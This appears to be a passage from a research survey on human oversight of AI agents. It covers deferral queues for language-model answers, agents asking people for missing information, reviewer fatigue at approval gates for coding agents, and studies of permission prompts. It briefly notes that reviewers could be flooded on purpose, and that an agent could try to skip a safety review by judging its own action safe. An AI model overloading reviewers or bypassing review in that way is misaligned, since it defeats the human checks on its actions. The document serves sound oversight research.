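*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) extends this work to language models that answer questions. For each question, the system either accepts the model's answer or puts the question in a queue for an expert. It receives only a confidence level, such as how many of 20 generated answers agree.

In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for an expert review, and 0.03 per round for each waiting question. One question arrives each round, and the expert finishes one with probability 0.35, so the expert can answer only about a third of the questions.

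The best rule sends a question to the expert when the chance that the model is wrong exceeds a threshold, which accounts for the review itself and any extra waiting that the question causes. This threshold has the same role as the value of a saved review when the gate works backwards, but it rises with the backlog.

The price is easiest to calculate in the last round, when no later questions can be delayed. If b questions are already waiting, the expert needs (b + 1)/0.35 rounds on average to finish them and the new one. The first of these rounds adds no waiting charge, so the price is

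0.25 + 0.03 × (b + 0.65)/0.35.

| Questions already waiting | Price of a place | Ask the expert if the model's accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

An answer with a 60% chance of being right therefore goes to the expert only if no more than one question is waiting. Earlier in the stream, the threshold for an empty queue is below 69%, because the new question may delay later ones.

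The system must learn how accurate the model is at each confidence level, and it gets a label only after the expert finishes a review. Saketos and colleagues' algorithm uses the lower end of the plausible range for each accuracy. This estimate is low when a level has few labels, so the algorithm sends more of that level's questions to the expert, unless the queue is too long. Without this caution, a few lucky answers could lead the system to accept all the model's later answers at that level and never discover the errors among them.

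Saketos and colleagues compare the algorithm with the best rule that knows the accuracies and faces the same queue. For K confidence levels and T rounds, the algorithm's extra loss grows in proportion to (K log T)/γ if every accuracy is at least γ away from the thresholds, and roughly in proportion to √(KT) in the worst case. They prove that no algorithm can do better in general, apart from logarithmic factors.

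Tests of the method used two small language models on two sets of math problems and one set of medical exam questions. A more aggressive version of the algorithm, which has no proof of its own, had the lowest extra cost in all six combinations of model and question set. On the medical questions, agreement among a model's answers was a poor guide to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A simpler method that treated the agreement score as the true accuracy had 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the aggressive version on these questions. On the math problems, where the score was more informative, the simpler method did about as well as the standard algorithm.

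Accounting for the queue made no difference when the expert answered every question before the next one arrived. With a slower expert, methods that ignored the queue generally did much worse. The experiments used the datasets' answer keys in place of a human expert, so they include neither human mistakes nor fatigue.

### What an agent can do while it waits

An agent can keep working after it asks a person for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models agents that are each missing one piece of information. In every period, an agent can search existing records, do work that does not depend on the answer, or wait. The person is available with some probability and answers at most one question per period. An agent that finds the answer itself can withdraw its question.

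Having other work can lead an agent to ask sooner, even though it could do that work while it searches. Suppose each period of delay carries a penalty of 1, as do sending a question and answering one. A search carries a penalty of 0.1 and has a 50% chance of success, and a second search would be pointless. The person is available half the time.

| Work left | Expected cost if the agent searches first | Expected cost if it asks first |
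|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no work left should search before asking the person, while an agent with one period of work left should ask at once. If the person is available, the agent works while the person answers. Otherwise, it searches. The cost difference is small, but the probability that the person has to answer rises from 50% to 75%. Asking few questions therefore does not always mean that agents use a person's time well.

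When several agents share one person, the best question to answer first depends on all the others. In one example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't there. With only these two, the person should help A first. If a third task arrives that only the person can resolve, the person should help B first, because A's search will probably succeed and leave the person free for the third task. Scores calculated separately for each task can't produce both choices, so an operator can't always use them to rank a queue.

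The paper proposes a policy that solves the problem exactly for every pair of tasks and uses the results to estimate how much the tasks delay each other. Suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can only wait for an answer. Each period of delay carries a penalty of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The less urgent agent waits two extra periods on average, so sharing the person adds 2 to the total penalty.

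If no search can succeed, the policy costs at most twice as much as the best possible one. On 864 synthetic cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was 0.07% above the optimum. It cost 18–31% less, on average, than three simple rules for when to ask.

Another test of the policy used language models that chose suppliers, with a script that stood in for the person and always gave the right answer. When the person was available a quarter of the time and searches were expensive, the policy cost 11.2% less on average than a version that ignored the other agents' need for help. There were only ten runs per setting, and this saving varied widely. When the person was always available and searches were still expensive, the two versions cost the same. These results concern requests for missing information. Safety reviews are different, because an agent can't be allowed to withdraw a review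 by deciding that its own action is safe.

### When more reviews catch fewer errors

In all these queue models, the hundredth review of the day is as careful as the first. Suppose instead that an agent takes 100 actions a day, ten of them wrong, and that the reviewer's chance of noticing an error falls as the daily workload rises:

d = 0.9 − 0.006 × number of reviews.

The number of errors caught depends on how well the gate ranks the actions. In the last row of the table, the 25 riskiest actions contain six errors, the next 25 contain two, and the remaining groups contain one each.

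| Actions reviewed | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of noticing an error | 75% | 60% | 45% | 30% |
| Errors caught, actions chosen at random | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Errors caught, riskiest actions first | 4.5 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

The best number of reviews is 75 if the gate chooses actions at random and 50 if it can rank them. Ranking lowers the number because the actions below the top 50 contain few errors, and reviewing them makes reviewers less careful with the top 50.

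An extra review is worthwhile only if it catches more errors than it causes the reviewer to miss elsewhere. When 50 actions are already on hold, they contain eight errors, and one more review lowers the chance of noticing each by 0.006, so the reviewer misses another 0.048 errors on average. The next action has a 4% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer would notice an error in it about 60% of the time, so reviewing it catches only about 0.024 errors on average.

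An operator who knew this curve could set ℓ to 50 and use the selection rules as before, but ℓ would then be the number of reviews at which the desk works best, not the largest number it can complete.

Turan uses a different fatigue curve in a simulation of approval gates for coding agents. The simulated reviewer notices every dangerous action during the first C reviews, and each further review lowers the chance of noticing one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. The test set has 125 agent actions, most of them deliberately difficult. Turan labelled them by hand, 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions the gate should block.

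| Reviews before fatigue begins (C) | Best share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the gate sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Each review in this simulation can only help with the action being reviewed. Sending every action to the reviewer gives worse results because routine actions early in the stream use up attention, leaving less for dangerous ones later. Someone could also overload a reviewer on purpose, so operators should treat a flood of requests as a security risk.

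This peak comes from a model, not an experiment on people. Turan states that it follows directly from the assumed curve and proposes a human study to measure the real curve. The share of dangerous actions that get through is high even at the best setting, partly because the automatic scorer is weak on such difficult cases. The 64% and 72% are therefore not targets for a real review desk.

### When reviewers disagree

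Fatigue makes d hard to measure, and so may disagreement between reviewers about which actions are dangerous. Turan measured a Fleiss' κ of 0.52, on a scale where 0 means reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 means they always agree. If reviewers would agree on 40% of the actions by chance, a κ of 0.52 corresponds to agreement on about 71%.

The three reviewers were language models, so 0.52 measures agreement among models, not people. Turan instructed one to be cautious, one to be pragmatic and one to be strict about compliance. The pragmatic one labelled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Their majority verdict matched Turan's own labels 74% of the time.

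Some of this disagreement is about how much risk to accept, and closer attention would not resolve it. Without a written standard, a gate may classify a reviewer as tired for approving an action that another careful reviewer would also have approved. The operator should therefore decide which actions are unacceptable before estimating d.

### Evidence from people

The evidence on human reviewers supports part of the fatigue model. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, testers were less likely to stop a dangerous command the later it came in a session, which is evidence that accuracy falls with volume. But the test doesn't show that they would have stopped more dangerous commands in total if they had received fewer prompts.

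*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who reviewed code changes written by AI agents and found that the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points from the least to the most experienced tenth of reviews. The changes did not get smaller over time, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period. The trend followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, so a general improvement in the agents is not an obvious explanation. However, the study measured approvals, not missed errors. Some reviewers may have learned when they could trust an agent, or how to give it better instructions.

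Other studies suggest that people stop reviewing altogether when there is too much to read. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said they gave up on permission information because of time pressure, fatigue or overload. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of them, and 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking. The paper attributes this partly to the hundreds of prompts users would otherwise have to answer in a session. Since the sample consists of reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

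Developers also find ways to shorten each review. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced users of software agents, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and some treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves time but makes the review depend on what the tests cover.

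Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours allotted to each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid on average. This supports the idea that reviewers become more lenient when they have less time per item. It does not isolate the effect of fatigue, because an examiner with fewer hours may be rushed without being tired.

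The display reviewers use may matter as much as the number of requests they get. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers used one of four displays to approve or deny actions proposed by an agent. Two of the displays contain the same facts, but one lists them chronologically, while the other links an action to earlier ones and shows their combined consequences. Every participant made 12 decisions, so the experiment can compare displays but not workloads.

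An operator could measure the curve for its own reviewers by mixing simulated dangerous actions with real ones on days with different workloads, and counting how many they stop. Distinguishing a 75% chance of noticing an error from a 60% chance would take about 150 simulated actions at each workload, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These tests would also use up reviews, so a small desk would have to spread them over many weeks.
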